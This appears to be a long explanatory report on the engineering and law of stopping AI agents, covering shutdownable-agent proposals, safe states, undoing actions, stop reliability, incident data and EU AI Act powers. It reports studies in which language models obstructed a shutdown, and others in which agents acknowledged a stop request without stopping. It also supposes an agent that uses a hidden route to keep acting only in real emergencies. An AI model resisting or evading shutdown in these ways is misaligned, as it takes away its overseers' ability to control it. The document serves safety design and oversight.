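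The argument's weak point is its assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Thorstad notes that a model trained not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake. Current models do generalise in this way, though imperfectly. The advice to include many shutdown requests in training still holds, since it would make a real one more familiar to the model.

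### An agent with no preference about when it stops

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping a different condition, that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short run and a long one, even a slight improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist being stopped.

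Thornley proposes training agents to have ordinary preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". His example of such a lack of preference is ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose the mint with chips over plain mint. Adding chips to the mint doesn't make them prefer it to pistachio.

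With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent pursues its goals while ignoring how likely each length of run is. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any given moment. It still plans and works, but it would give up nothing to delay being shut down. The proposal's main attraction is that this holds even for an agent with bad goals, such as one that cares only about making paperclips, so developers don't have to get the agent's other goals right first.

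The training method penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and keeps it from remembering its earlier choices, so the agent learns to choose at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) test the method on reinforcement learners and language models. They measure neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices between lengths. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.47. In small grid worlds, where an agent moves around collecting coins, the trained agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness.

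Thorstad replies that the usefulness score does not show how much a neutral agent gives up, because it compares an agent only with the best result for the same length of run. Suppose a short run can collect one coin and a long run 100. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet its usefulness score is perfect. An ordinary agent would take the long run every time and collect 100. Adding coins to the long run widens the gap without limit.

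For most office work this drawback seems bearable, since the supervisor decides how long the agent runs. It is more serious when an agent must act to keep running, for example by recharging a battery. An agent of this kind might not renew its own lease either, so a company would have to give that job to other software.

The least certain step is generalizing from grid worlds to capable agents. Random choice between a short and a long game may not carry over to a model that is halfway through a month's work and has worked out what the training was for. Thornley also aims only for agents that don't resist being stopped. He doesn't claim that they would repair a broken stop button or make sure their sub-agents had a stop button, so developers would still have to handle those problems separately.

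### Putting the stop before everything else

Another approach, described in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli and colleagues, 2025), keeps the agent's goals but gives shutdown commands strict priority over all other tasks. An agent that pays invoices would first compare its options by whether they respect the shutdown command. It would consider how many invoices each option pays only if the options were equal in that respect. The term "non-Archimedean" means that no number of paid invoices can make up for ignoring a stop.

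Unlike the first example, this does not require finding the right reward, because there is no value of *c* to set. But it assumes that preferences about the shutdown command are simple enough for a reasoner of limited ability to understand. "Stop" may be simple for a program on one computer, but when an agent has payments in progress and a sub-agent at another company, it is much less clear which option best respects the command.

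Strict priority can also be too strong. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 against requiring an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Under a literal strict ordering, the invoice agent would give up a whole day's work to make a missed stop one billionth less likely. Treating risks below some threshold as equal would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose the threshold.

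### What tests of language models have found

In controlled tests, models have obstructed shutdown even when told to allow it. Schlatter and colleagues, in the most comprehensive assessment that Thorstad discusses, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced obstruction to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the shutdown took priority over everything else.

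These figures are weaker evidence of a will to survive than they may appear, because the models had a task to finish and, at first, no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped obstructing the shutdown when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave the reason for it. Thorstad adds that the study used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern. The models named here are all several generations old, and newer ones could be better or worse.

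The dependence on wording is still a practical problem. In an emergency, a supervisor is more likely to type "stop" than to explain the reason and the procedure, so an agent that complies only with carefully worded requests is unreliable in that situation, whatever its motives. A company can test its own agents by interrupting runs with terse, ambiguous and fully explained orders to stop and comparing how often the agents comply with each kind.

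Each proposal above works only under conditions that nobody can fully verify in a large language model. Training an agent to accept a stop is still worthwhile because it makes the other safeguards less likely to be tested.

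## Safe states, clean-up and restarting

An agent that obeys a stop order can still do harm by stopping. A safe state is a condition in which a halted system causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. A lathe is usually safe once it stops moving. Other systems need some functions to keep running after the stop, and someone has to decide beforehand which ones.

### How a chemical plant comes to rest

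A running chemical plant uses its own equipment to control heat, pressure and reactive material. For example, a pump may circulate cold water to remove the heat from a reaction. Cutting power to the whole plant stops the pump, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The pressure rises, and the vessel may burst or release toxic gas.

The automatic shutdown layer that Perez describes consists of sensors, logic and valves. For this vessel, they might work in the following order:

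1. A sensor reports that the temperature has passed its limit.
2. The logic closes the feed valve, so no new material enters.
3. The cooling pump keeps running, on backup power if necessary, until the reaction dies down.
4. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens into a tank that can hold the discharge.
5. Operators switch off the pump once the vessel is cool.

In a common design, losing power or the control signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. For example, one spring can push the feed valve shut while another holds the cooling valve open. Designers choose each valve's position separately because turning everything off would be dangerous. An agent's designers can likewise make the gateway, when it loses contact with the supervisor, refuse new payments but still allow requests to recall earlier ones.

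A system also has to stay in its safe state. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Someone could make a similar mistake with an AI agent by switching off a server that also runs the gateway blocking the agent's payments.

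### Safe states for AI systems

| What the stop interrupts | Harm from simply halting | Safe state | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to 10,000 customer records, 6,000 of them done | Other programs mix old and new records | All records old or all new | The database's engineers |
| A trade with only one of its two halves in place | Losses grow while nobody manages the position | No new agent orders, and a human trader in charge of the position | The trading firm |
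| A driverless car crossing a junction | The car blocks traffic and ambulances | Parked out of the way, with its doors unlocked | The car company, with remote operators and recovery crews |
| A model that ranks a hospital's emergency patients | Urgent cases wait unnoticed | Nurses rank patients by a written procedure | The hospital |
| A model that answers a bank's phones | Customers can't report stolen cards | Staff take the urgent calls | The bank |

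Databases have a standard solution called a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. If a stop interrupts the group, the database discards the unfinished transaction. This works well within one database, but it can't cover an email or a payment at another company.

Trading agents are harder to stop safely. Suppose an agent buys €1 million of shares and is about to sell futures of the same value to cancel the market risk. If a stop arrives between the two orders, a 3% fall in the market costs the firm €30,000. Automatically selling all the shares may not be safe either, because a large, hurried sale can push the price down. The firm needs a trader who can see what the agent intended and place the second order by another route.

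A vehicle's safe state depends on where it is. Perez notes that on current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes when the train is at a platform, but between stations the driver may continue to the next platform, where people can get off. Likewise, a driverless car in a junction should clear it before stopping, if it can still drive safely.

The model's provider can't prepare a hospital's fallback, because it doesn't know which patients or tasks depend on the model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work and that organisations need to plan for one. Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption. If a bank's model answers 1,000 calls an hour and its 20 employees can each answer six, only 120 callers an hour will reach a person when the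 model stops. The bank should decide beforehand to take calls about stolen cards first, and its staff need to practise taking them without the model.

Switching to another provider's model is a quicker fallback if the organisation has already tested that model on the same work. This would have helped customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

A stop may also leave earlier damage in place. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. The safe state therefore has to include a water reserve.

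### Slow, restrict, isolate or stop

A full stop can do harm, so a supervisor may prefer to start with a milder measure. The supervisor can slow the agent by limiting its actions per minute, restrict what it can do, or isolate it by cutting its connections to other systems while leaving it running for investigators to examine. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar range of measures for markets in which many AI agents trade with each other. Automatic "circuit breakers" would begin with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity.

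The objection is that each failed step wastes time, and a supervisor who misunderstands the threat can't tell which step will work and is likely to choose one that fits the wrong problem. In 2014, the control room at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, received high-pressure alarms. According to Perez, the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

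A rough calculation shows when the milder step is worth trying. Let *q* be the chance that it works, *m* the minutes needed to find out, *h* the harm per minute if it doesn't, and *S* the cost of a full stop. If the milder step itself costs little, it is the better first choice when

(1 − *q*) × *h* × *m* < *q* × *S*.

Suppose a full stop costs €30,000, a failed restriction allows €10,000 of harm a minute, and the supervisor needs five minutes to notice the failure. If the fault is familiar and a restriction has an 80% chance of working, the expected harm from restricting first is €10,000 and the expected saving is €24,000, so restricting first makes sense. If the fault is unfamiliar and the chance is 30%, the expected harm is €35,000 and the expected saving is €9,000, so the supervisor should stop the agent at once.

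Fallbacks also reduce *S*, so a hospital whose nurses can take over smoothly can justify stopping its model on weaker evidence.

### The first hours after a stop

After the finance manager has stopped the invoice agent that was paying a fraudster's accounts, the clean-up has five parts:

1. Freeze any credentials of the agent and its sub-agents that still work, apart from the one for recalling payments.
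2. List the actions that are in flight or scheduled, using the bank's records as well as the agent's log. Mark each one as done, not done or unknown. A payment request that received no answer is unknown, and a company that treats it as failed may pay twice.
3. Copy the evidence before anyone repairs or restarts anything. This includes the conversation, the agent's memory files, the tool logs, and the versions of the model, program and rules in use. The copies belong in storage that the agent can't alter.
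4. Reverse the completed actions where possible, and compensate for the others.
5. Tell the people affected what happened and what they should do.

These steps overlap. The call to the bank shouldn't wait until someone has copied every log, because a recall may be possible for only a few minutes. But Perez notes that cutting the power may corrupt the logs, which would destroy evidence. Isolating the agent before shutting it down gives investigators time to copy its working memory, provided the agent can no longer reach anything harmful. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the measurements it produces while running) when the government orders a stop.

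Telling people affected by a stop what has happened can prevent further harm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers that it had. The doors stayed shut, and about 13 people climbed out onto the track. Similarly, suppliers who aren't told that a payment has been frozen may send the invoice again and create a duplicate.

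### Undoing what the agent has done

Restoration returns things exactly to their earlier condition, while compensation is a new action, such as a refund, that makes up for the old one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change.

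| Completed action | Can the company restore the earlier state? | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a private file | Yes, from a saved copy | |
| Paid a supplier | No, someone else has to return the money | Ask for a refund |
| Emailed a customer | No, the customer may have read it | Send a correction |
| Disclosed a password | No | Replace the password and check whether anyone used it |
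| Disclosed a medical record | No | Warn the patient |

Deleting a sent message removes a copy, but people who have read it still know what it said. If it disclosed a password, changing the password makes that knowledge useless, but a patient can't change a disclosed diagnosis.

Even restoring a file can go wrong. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the old version always recovered the original text, but it also erased anything a colleague had added since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the agent and the colleague had edited separate paragraphs. When their edits overlapped, the software correctly left the decision to a person.

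For a series of actions, engineers use a method called a saga, which pairs each step with a compensating step. After a failure, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose the agent created a supplier's record, paid the supplier €4,000 and emailed a receipt. The company would email a correction, request a refund and then close the record. If it closed the record first, it might have nowhere to book the refund.

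*POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system in which a language model generates compensating steps when it plans the work, and STRATUS, in which an "undo agent" keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that a hallucination could make matters worse in SagaLLM, because the model has to find both the right compensating operation and the details it needs. This is a serious weakness after an emergency stop, when the model itself may be faulty. Developers can write the common compensating steps in advance and have a person approve any that a model proposes.

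They should also identify the actions that have no adequate compensation. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes and put 115 of them, about a fifth, in the least reversible one. These ratings are drafts, and the real share may be higher. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75, judged 67 tools less reversible and judged 6 more reversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for every action that cannot be compensated.

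Perez suggests delaying when actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, a mail program could hold a message before release, and a deleted file could remain recoverable for a month. If an agent pays €4,000 every two minutes, a 30-minute hold means a stop can still cancel 15 payments, worth €60,000. Delaying an urgent medical order would be harmful, so such actions need an exception.

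### Restarting without repeating

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's conversation and progress. Restoring it returns the agent to that point but does not reverse changes in the outside world. If the company saved a checkpoint at 17:30 and the agent paid an invoice at 17:35, the restored agent has no memory of the payment and may pay the invoice again.

How the supervisor stopped the agent can affect whether it repeats completed work when it restarts. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five widely used frameworks for building agents. One of them, LangGraph, did not repeat completed work after a pause for approval, but did repeat it after someone forcibly killed the process. Another, CrewAI, repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. A company should therefore test a restart after each kind of stop it might use.

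The usual remedy for repeated actions is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a tool that receives the same key twice within 24 hours returns the first result without acting again. This time limit is adjustable. If an investigation after a stop lasts from Friday to Monday, a 24-hour key will expire before the system restarts and won't prevent a duplicate payment.

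The key also has to stay the same when the agent restarts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time. A restored agent that words the payment note differently, or tries again much later, would produce a new key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, found a similar problem in a simulated bank. The agent generated a new reference number after each restoration, and all 10 restored runs paid twice, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restoration. The test was small and used one model. To prevent double payments, the agent program, not the model, should create the key from something stable, such as the invoice number, and store it before sending the request.

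Many services don't accept keys. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examined a set of tools in which only two of the 11 kinds of write request that needed a key could take one. Without a key, the program can check whether the payment is at the bank before trying again. If the payment is there, the program doesn't need to retry. If it isn't, the first request may still be on its way, so the program can safely repeat it only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Otherwise, the program should report the outcome as unknown and ask a person.

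A single approval can also trigger an action more than once. In Khan's tests, when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, the approved action usually ran once for each process. The service that checks approvals should keep its own record of which ones an agent has used, so that a second process or a run restored from an old checkpoint can't use them again.

### What to require before permissions return

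Tomašev and colleagues call for "safe resumption procedures" for use when analysis shows that an interruption was unwarranted. These procedures are even more necessary after a justified stop, because the fault that prompted it may still be present.

Aviation offers a stricter model. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez emphasises that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on completing the accident investigation.

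For the invoice agent, comparable proof would include a repair that blocks the original fraudulent invoices, a payment list with no unknown entries, new credentials, and a successful test of the stop itself. A period of supervised work adds limited evidence. An agent that still mishandled 1% of payments at random would have about a 5% chance of processing 300 payments without an error. But fraud isn't random, and processing 300 honest invoices correctly is little evidence of how the agent would handle a forged one. Replaying the original attack and variations of it is a much better test.

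Permissions can then return in stages, as they did with Fable 5. The agent might first read invoices, then propose payments for a person to approve, then make small payments without approval. Each stage needs a condition for moving on and another for going back. Someone also has to decide whether the conditions have been met. Perez found that none of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service. A company can name this person beforehand for its own agents, preferably choosing someone whose targets don't depend on the agent running.

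## How reliable stops are

A successful test before restarting an agent shows that the stop worked that day, but not how likely it is to work six months later in an emergency. Engineers who build shutdown systems for chemical plants use a measure called the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the shutdown fails when needed. The measure comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, and the process industries use it under a companion standard, IEC 61511.

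IEC 61508 groups shutdown functions into four safety integrity levels. *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives the range for each level.

| Safety integrity level | Probability that the stop fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

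### Hidden faults and test intervals

The calculation concerns faults that nobody notices. For example, the invoice agent's gateway might keep forwarding payments but no longer be able to receive stop orders. Everything would then look normal until the next test or emergency. If the gateway crashed instead, payments would stop and someone would repair it.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, assume that hidden faults arise at a constant rate *λ* and that a test at regular intervals *τ* finds any fault and leaves the stop as good as new. Just after a test, the probability that the stop is broken is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about *λτ* just before the next test, so the average is

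PFD ≈ *λτ* / 2.

Suppose the stop develops 0.1 hidden faults a year, or one every ten years. With yearly tests, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, so the stop fails in one emergency out of 20. With monthly tests, the probability is about 0.004, or one in 240. More frequent testing moves the stop from the level 1 range to the level 2 range. The rate of 0.1 is an illustration, since real failure rates for agents' stops are hard to find.

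If the agents keep working while the stop is being repaired, the repair adds *λ* times the repair time to the risk. For a one-month repair, this is about 0.008, twice the figure for monthly testing. Pausing the agents until the stop works again removes this part of the risk.

### Two stops with a shared weakness

A second stop helps most if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the company can either block payments at the gateway or revoke the agent's credential. Each stop develops an average of 0.1 hidden faults a year, and the company tests both on the same day each year. The probability that both are broken when needed is (*λτ*)² / 3, or about 0.003. This is slightly more than 0.05 × 0.05, the product of their individual average probabilities, because both stops are most likely to be broken just before the annual test.

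In practice, some faults disable both. If these make up a share *β* of each stop's faults, the probability of failure becomes

PFD ≈ ((1 − *β*)*λτ*)² / 3 + *βλτ* / 2.

With *β* at 10%, the two terms are 0.0027 and 0.005, for a total of about 0.008. Shared faults are a tenth of all faults but account for almost two-thirds of the risk.

| Set-up | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One stop | 0.05 | 0.004 |
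| Two stops, 10% of faults shared | 0.008 | 0.0004 |
| Two stops, 80% of faults shared | 0.04 | 0.003 |

One stop tested monthly is more reliable than two stops tested yearly, even when the two share few faults. If they share most of their faults, the second stop adds very little reliability.

Two stops that use the same login service are close to that last case. If the service goes down, or its list of authorised people is wrong, the supervisor can use neither stop. Something similar happened at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, when its network failed for about two hours on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the outage took down Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, which was part of the customer control panel's login. Customers who had no open session or access token could not log in to make urgent changes. Security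 checks also kept some Cloudflare staff from the tools they needed for the repair.

Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. A company with two stops for its agents could likewise let one stop accept a hardware key without the usual login. It could also test the stops six months apart instead of on the same day. If staff then check both stops whenever one fails a test, they find shared faults in half the time on average, with no extra tests.

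### Faults that tests miss

The formula assumes that every test finds every fault. In the 61508 Association's example, closing a valve and timing it reveals most of its faults but not an internal leak, so the test covers 85% of them. The rest remain until somebody restores the valve to as-new condition. Suppose a monthly drill finds 85% of the faults in an agent's stop and a full inspection every two years finds the others. The probability of failure is then

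0.85 × 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 2 / 2 ≈ 0.019,

which is more than four times the 0.004 that a perfect monthly test would give. Most of it comes from the faults that the drill can't find.

In the Association's example, which covers a complete shutdown system of pressure sensors, electronics and valves, the valves deserve the most testing. They account for about 80% of the probability of failure, while the electronics that decide to close them account for less than 0.1%. The probability of failure may be divided differently in an AI agent's stop system, but a test that checks only whether the console sends the stop order omits the part that carries it out, which is the equivalent of the valves.

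Using a stop can also cause damage that incomplete tests fail to reveal. Cloudflare had a kill switch for disabling faulty traffic rules and had used it successfully several times (Cloudflare, 2025). On 5 December 2025, staff followed the standard procedure to switch off some internal test rules. This was the first time they had used the switch on a rule that ran other rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but the software then looked for the rule's results, found none and returned errors. For 25 minutes, the errors affected websites that accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. The bug had been in the code for years, but no earlier use of the switch had exposed it.

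Such a bug is hard to fit into the formula, because software doesn't wear out between tests. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that the IEC 61508 average is aimed mainly at hardware. For software that acts on demand, it suggests a constant probability of failure at each demand. Testing then doesn't restore anything, but each success is evidence that the probability is low. A short run of successes is limited evidence, though. With 95% confidence, twelve successful monthly drills rule out only a failure probability above about 22%. The tests also have to resemble real emergencies, and a software update can make the old results irrelevant.

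Neither model covers an agent that adapts to the stop, because both assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect whether the stop works. Suppose an agent has found a second route to the bank and uses it in one real emergency out of five, but never in a drill. Even after a thousand successful drills, the probability of failure in a real emergency would still be at least 0.2. The same applies to a human attacker who waits for the right moment. Keeping the agent away from the enforcement point and having testers try to get around the stop are more useful against such behaviour than more drills.

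### What to measure in a drill

A stop can appear to work when it hasn't. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests on an agent program that Joshi built. Four seconds into a 30-second command, the tester interrupted the program from the keyboard. The program immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took full effect. This happened in all three runs, and any drill that relied on the status message would have recorded a success. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that the agent's tools had started were still alive one second after the program had exited. These figures describe one private program.

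Joshi recommends testing the stop in each phase of the agent's work: before a request goes to the model, while the reply is arriving, while an approval request is open, while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. Some faults depend on exact timing, so Joshi suggests repeating the test with an open approval request 30 times. In one such fault, the approval request stays on the screen after the stop, and a late click on "Allow" still runs the action.

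The test can also be faulty. Joshi's program can run in two ways, but the standard test run covered only one, so dozens of failures in the other went unnoticed. One remedy is to break the stop deliberately in a spare copy and see whether the drill detects it. Another is to hold some drills on the live system, since a test system may have different logins, network routes or software versions. Starting live drills with a few agents would be sensible after Cloudflare's experience in December.

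Stops that people rarely use need drills more than stops they use often. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula is for functions needed less than once a year. In about three weeks of one person's use, Joshi's program recorded 40 turns that the user stopped and 320 that finished. Someone who uses a stop button that often would soon notice if it did nothing. An order to revoke every agent's credentials may go unused for years, so only a drill will show whether it works before it is needed.

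Suppose the supplier of the invoice agents arranges with 50 customers to stop their agents on a Tuesday afternoon. The 50 agents have 150 sub-agents between them. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last action | 11 minutes | Half the agents stopped within 3 seconds, but staff had to find four sub-agents by hand |
| Agents and sub-agents reached | 196 of 200 | The register of sub-agents was missing four entries |
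| Actions completed after the command | 12 payments | Nine were already at the bank, and three came from the missing sub-agents |
| False stops since the last drill | 2 | An anomaly monitor misread the end of the quarter |
| Time to restore | 40 minutes | Staff had to check every payment in flight |

The four sub-agents are the most important finding, and an average stopping time would hide them, so the supplier should report the slowest case as well as the typical one. It should also count payments from the bank's records. It also helps to split the time to restore into stages. In Cloudflare's December outage, the faulty change took about a minute to spread and about another to undo, but 21 minutes passed between declaring the incident and reversing the change.

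Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested stop signals in a simulated task with six models. When software outside the model ended the run as soon as a stop signal appeared, all 120 runs stopped without another action. None of the 60 runs without a signal stopped by mistake. When the same signal only asked the agent to stop, it did so in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and the agents took 195 further actions in total. The models were older ones, so current models may comply more often.

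The software was almost certain to end a run once it had detected the signal, so the enforced result is not very surprising. The 120 successes are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. The larger uncertainty is whether a real agent has processes running that the software does not control.

Acknowledgements need to be counted separately from stops. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, two OpenAI models received the stop request as a message in the conversation. They acknowledged it in all 20 runs and stopped in none. Runs without a stop request are also useful for checking the scoring. An early version of the scoring wrongly counted an acknowledgement in one such run because it searched for a word that was also part of the test account's name.

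Published figures on how reliably stops work are scarce, and none seem to come from a large AI developer or a regulator. Cloudflare's account of its April drill gives the number of participants but no response times or success rates. California's quarterly data on driverless cars will include similar figures, but not before July 2028. Until developers publish drill results, a customer can require them in the contract.

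### How often harmful systems are stopped

Drills measure what happens when somebody uses a stop, while Perez examined how often anything stopped AI systems that had caused harm. The study used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez settled their disagreements with rules fixed in advance and some personal review, then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

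| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops were automatic cut-offs inside the system. Companies, infrastructure providers, courts and government agencies made the rest.

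The 80% is not a probability of failure on demand, because most of these incidents involved no stop that could have failed, and a working stop may prevent the harm that would have put an incident in the database. Suppose people use a stop 1,000 times and it fails 50 times. If the database includes all 50 failures but only 10 of the 950 successes, 83% of the recorded incidents will show no successful stop, although the stop worked 95% of the time.

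The 340 unused stops point to a risk that the engineering formula leaves out. If staff fail to use a stop in one emergency out of five, and the stop itself fails 5% of the time, 24% of emergencies go unstopped. Monthly testing could reduce the stop's own failure rate to 0.4%, but about 20% of emergencies would still go unstopped. At that point, clearer triggers and better training would help far more than more testing.

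Authority was missing in 80% of the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. Perez's example is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending. The courts kept using it after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and no institution was set up to suspend it. But the 80% figure depends heavily on one coding rule. The models had to classify harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Someone who thinks the main problem is the lack of reliable screening technology would classify many of these gaps as technical.

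Perez tested this by reclassifying the 78 cases that the rule had settled when the models disagreed, which reduced the legal share to 68%. But the rule also appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Leaving out those 249 gives a legal share of 67%, and counting them all as technical gives 41%. Missing authority is a common problem, but whether it is more common than missing technology depends on how one classifies deepfakes.

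Other judgements were uncertain too. In 80% of incidents the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez also reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed their answers in five. Nobody measured how well the models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical.

For agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision, the pattern is reversed. The missing part was technical in 30 of 35 cases. The coding rule for online content can't explain this, but the sample is small and consists mostly of vehicles and robots. The 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. In the vehicle and robot cases that Perez describes, the missing technology was the ability to detect a hazard in time. In 2016,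 for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and a better stop button would not have helped its driver. The six software agent cases are too few to show what agents that send email or make payments usually lack.

Perez classified only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting the same political claims into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Both could be ordinary faults, so neither is good evidence that a system tried to avoid being stopped. The low count is only weak reassurance about current agents, since half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier and the data end before the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. The database would also omit any agent that avoided a stop unnoticed.

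## Who may order a stop by law

When a system could have been stopped but wasn't, Perez usually traced the failure to the law, because someone had the means to halt the system but nobody had clear authority to do so. A law that grants this authority must specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

Suppose a hospital's AI system for ranking emergency patients starts ranking people with heart attacks too low. Staff may be able to switch off the ranking alone, or they may have to switch off the whole admissions system. The decision to do so could belong to a nurse, the hospital's management, the system's developer or a regulator. Two missed heart attacks might be enough evidence to order a stop, or the regulator might want a study of several thousand patients. A nurse who has seen the mistakes may have no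 say if the law accepts only the developer's test results as evidence.

### Seven instruments out of 40

Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI, from laws and treaties to technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. An instrument counted if it lets a public authority order a stop, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a built-in means of stopping.

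Of the seven laws, only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and the older of two Korean laws apply to a system that is already running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a particular use of it. Under the labelling rule in California's AI Transparency Act, for example, if a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

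The count makes stop requirements look somewhat rarer than they are. It includes 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would give seven in 28 instruments. Another nine of the 40 are technical standards or voluntary commitments by companies, which could hardly contain a binding order. The survey also leaves out vehicle codes, including California's power to order driverless cars out of an area.

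### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties. If the hospital's system counts as high-risk under the Act, these parties could act as follows.

1. The member of staff who oversees the system can interrupt it. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to include "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
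2. Under Article 26(5), the hospital must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider and the national authority.
3. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that the system breaks the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. This is the first step that could protect patients in other hospitals.
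4. The national market surveillance authority can order a correction, withdrawal or recall under Article 79, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system itself. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers missing paperwork.
5. If the fault is in a general-purpose model on which the system is built, the European Commission can require the model's developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93(1)(c). A developer that refuses risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

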